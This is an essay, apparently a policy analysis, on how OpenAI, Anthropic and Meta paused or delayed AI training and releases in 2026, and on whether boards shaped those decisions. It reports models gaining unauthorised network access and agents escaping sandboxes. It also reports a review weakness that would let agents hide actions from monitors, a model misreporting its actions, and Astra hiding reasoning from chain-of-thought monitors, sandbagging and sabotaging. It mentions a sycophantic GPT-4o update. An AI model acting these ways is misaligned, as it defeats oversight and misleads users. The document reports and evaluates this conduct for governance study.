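| Announced 18 August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run | None for the pause itself | Sam Altman, chief executive | Up to about $1.9 billion | The largest run restarts on 28 August |
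| Announced 31 August 2026 | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training | None known | Anthropic | Several weeks of some training | Anthropic's newest model in early November is Mythos 5.2 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra although its reasoning is harder to monitor | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | OpenAI | A longer delay | OpenAI pauses training again 17 days later |
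| Reported 15 September 2026 | Meta delays a Muse model | None known | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Unknown | Zuckerberg suggests the industry needs no general slowdown |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | None known | OpenAI | Up to about $1.5 billion | Training resumes on 1 October |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Sales from a planned October release | OpenAI says other models will follow soon |

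### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of selling it to everyone, Anthropic gave access to several dozen companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

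Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Its executives could have put the model on general sale without breaking any published rule, but decided against it. Axios reports that the company released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

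Restricting access to Mythos Preview must have cost Anthropic some revenue, since most of its revenue comes from new models. But customers without access could still buy its other models, and a company short of computing power gives up less when it restricts a model that is expensive to run.

### OpenAI slows Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

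Before it was certain, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. In the biology example, this would mean treating the model as dangerous once nine of the thirty volunteers had succeeded, until a larger trial showed otherwise. Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, which makes this the clearest case in 2026 of a developer slowing its own work because of a threshold it had published.

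The cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, but no earlier release date was public, so outsiders can't know how much of that time was delay. The Chinese business outlet Yicai put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or about $515 million a week. If all 27 days were delay and Astra would have raised revenue by a tenth, OpenAI lost about $200 million in sales.

OpenAI also restricted what it sold, at first giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

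OpenAI published four posts about Astra's risks between 7 August and 3 September, and none of them mentions the board or its safety committee. The company reached its first conclusion one night and announced it the next day. That left little time for a formal board meeting, though executives could have phoned the directors.

### Two training pauses

After its models broke into other companies' systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to sell. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pause to this incident and to early test results on Astra. It also held back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customers' products continued. According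 to Yicai, Altman said he still expected new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had new security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and its staff's use of its frontier models. It had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolated systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

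OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published an outside review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards to the reviewers, who had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore relied on its own view of its security when it decided to restart.

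OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Yicai reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, or about $135 million a day. If a pause delays all of OpenAI's later products by its full length, the company bears that many extra days of losses before it reaches the same point. On that assumption, the two-week pause in August would have cost about $1.9 billion and the 11-day pause in September about $1.5 billion. The true figures are probably well below that because much of the company's work continued, but they could be higher if customers left for a rival and never came back.

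A change OpenAI made in August may outlast both pauses. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The work therefore stops when the teams are unsure, whereas under a veto it continues unless someone decides to block it. No director takes part, but this rule may be more useful than a committee when a model misbehaves during training, because a committee first has to hear about the problem.

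### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on the difficulty of balancing this against "laziness". A model that gives up at every obstacle is useless. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, but a persistent model may also be more likely to bypass obstacles it should respect.

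The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. No other public account comes as close to explaining how one of these decisions started.

Jain did not cite a threshold or a clause of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could have done so, because *Path to Astra* had listed unauthorised actions by the model itself as one of two dangers that OpenAI's safeguards must cover at the "Critical" level. An unpublished "bar" is less useful to outsiders, because they can't check whether the next model meets it and OpenAI can lower it without amending a document.

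The decision was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI gave up only one upgrade in a busy series. Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* that the company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and that a spokesperson said more were on the way. But the decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

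Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but objects that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. Nobody outside OpenAI could have required it to hold the model back because of those test results, or stopped it from releasing the model.

### Anthropic's suspension and Meta's delay

In mid-August, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Its own models had also gained access to outside organisations' systems during tests, after somebody mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

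On 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two companies therefore behaved more alike than their public statements in mid-August implied. By then Anthropic's scaling policy no longer contained a promise to pause, so these steps were also voluntary.

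Halting outside evaluations lowers the chance that a model under test will reach a real company's systems, but it also removes people who could contradict management about what the model can do. A developer that halts them for several weeks should delay any launch that depends on the missing tests.

Meta's case is much less well documented. In September, Zuckerberg said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Meta has not published the test results, the length of the delay or an account of who proposed it. Its advertising business pays for its AI research, so a late model threatens Meta less than it would OpenAI or Anthropic.

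This limited evidence is still useful for the comparison, because Meta held back a model although no director could have forced Zuckerberg to do so. A delay alone therefore does not show that an independent board is doing its job.

### Anthropic since its listing

Hindustan Times reports that on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure."

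Anthropic came under business pressure soon after its listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November. No public evidence connects the fall with a safety decision. It is too early to say whether the listing has changed how Anthropic behaves, because no decision to hold back a model, or to launch one against advice, had come to light in those nine days.

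Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei explained his pacing policy to CNBC by saying AI had taken the industry from driving at 60 miles an hour to being able to drive at 200, and that Anthropic might choose 90. The article also reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be 120 on Amodei's scale. The analogy is too loose to prove that he is breaking his promise, but pacing at Anthropic has so far meant going faster than before.

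Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Both accounts are mostly about the years before the listing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a more demanding test for investors, whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target. Anthropic has not yet had to report a missed revenue target as a listed company.

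### Releases that went ahead

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, when it was among the best models available, and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. A model card costs very little, so money doesn't fully explain the delay. More probably, nobody at Google had the job of stopping the launch until the card was ready.

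The following month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it so flattering that it praised foolish and sometimes harmful ideas. In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users who tried the update liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days later and called the launch the wrong decision. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even if the evidence was testers' impressions rather than scores.

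This case is closer to the biology example than any of the delays are. Testers had a doubt they couldn't quantify, management had favourable numbers, and the launch went ahead. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like progress by comparison, since researchers raised concerns there too and the company listened.

Some launches led to unresolved disputes, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI released Grok 4 without the report it had promised.

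The release of Astra itself is mixed evidence. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards considerably. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also had further filters in case Astra failed to refuse.

But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

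OpenAI says in its defence that Astra was instructed to do these things and was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a monitor that a model can sometimes fool is less reliable for counting how often the model misbehaves. Leadership had to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a reasonable committee could have asked for more time. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's committee did.

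### Why companies held back

Most of these decisions were probably responses to something that had already gone wrong. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's suspension all followed incidents in which models gained unauthorized access. OpenAI insisted that its August measures were more than a reaction to July's breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Astra slowdown partly supports this, because a test result prompted it. But the breach affected how OpenAI interpreted its tests and which ones it ran, including one built for Astra that imitated the conditions of the July incident. Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of those trials, and Astra never did.

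Fear of liability explains the Astra slowdown well, because SB 53 was already in force and OpenAI's framework is fairly clear that a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development. It explains the GPT-6.1 Astra case less directly, because OpenAI cited no rule. But by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might sue, and if OpenAI had just released another model with the same fault, it would find it hard to claim it hadn't known.

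OpenAI seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mostly on its own initiative, though it may have wanted the government to notice. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the model, which suggests that the company decided first. OpenAI announced the decision on the eve of a meeting between AI executives and President Trump, but Trump had been dismissing calls for stronger guardrails, so holding back a model was unlikely to please him. Officials were also preparing a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, which might have given OpenAI a reason to show that it could restrain itself.

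Staff had more influence. OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had led safety or mission work had left by August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's employees defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and the same threat may have encouraged caution in 2026. But no ultimatum is public, and managers who take their researchers' advice aren't necessarily giving in to pressure.

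After the August pause, Yicai reported that some people online suspected marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Calling a model "Critical" does signal to customers that it is powerful, and a pause that ends before most people notice it can bring publicity with little disruption. OpenAI also resumed training on 1 October but did not say so for three weeks. However, investors were already disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter, and shelving a model was unlikely to reassure them. Astra's release a few weeks later also makes a failed training run an unlikely explanation for the August pause. For GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was dangerous or just performed poorly.

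The explanation that executives acted on their own judgement fits every one of these decisions, which makes it hard to test. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, which came before the summer's incidents and was not required by the company's policy. The disagreement in mid-August also supports it. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents and faced the same laws and the same administration, yet one announced a pause while the other argued that it did not need one. Pressures common to both companies can't easily explain that difference.

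In August, Altman said OpenAI would coordinate with the industry on standards but "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss him in 2023, called the pause a positive sign.

### Evidence that a board changed an outcome

A board changes an outcome if management would have done something else without it. To establish this, an outsider would need to know what managers proposed, how the directors responded and what the company then did.

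A delay by itself is very weak evidence that a safety committee insisted on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's executives would have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 80% of the time if left alone and 95% of the time if the committee insisted. Someone who thought the committee was equally likely to have insisted or kept quiet, and then learned that OpenAI had shelved the model, should raise the probability that it insisted from 50% to only about 54%. Minutes showing that managers proposed an October launch and the committee refused would settle the matter.

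A director's recorded objection would be good evidence of the board's influence if managers changed course soon afterwards, although the managers might already have had doubts. A statement that a committee "reviewed" a release is much weaker evidence. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its safety committee had reviewed the test results for its o1 model before launch. This shows that the directors received the results, but not that they asked for anything.

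AI developers have published objections from evaluators and testers, but none has published a comparable objection by one of its directors, or a case in which the board reversed management's decision to release a model. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers had doubts about GPT-4o. The closest public example of a board acting on its own is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but that decision was about the chief executive rather than a model release, and it lasted five days.

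A safety committee's influence is hardest to detect when it doesn't appear in the minutes. Executives may drop a launch before proposing it because they expect the committee to refuse. Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. His arrival might have made executives more careful, but so might the incident of 20 September. Managers' drafts and emails could help distinguish these explanations if they mention what the committee was likely to accept. Otherwise, finding a pattern would require comparing many decisions made before and after changes in the committee's membership.

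Companies need not publish much of this. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the tax law professor Ellen Aprill as saying, "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed." Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in the same article that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's executives to defer to the board on a release. If they don't have to ask the directors, there may be no vote to record.

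Boeing's board papers became public because stockholders obtained them and sued after two crashes. AI developers could provide better evidence without waiting for a disaster. A year after each major launch, a company could publish the date on which its directors received the test results, what managers recommended and how the directors voted. By then the model would usually be out of date and disclosure would do little commercial harm. A single refusal followed by a delay would be much easier to interpret than a long run of unanimous approvals, which might occur because managers were bringing only safe proposals to the board.
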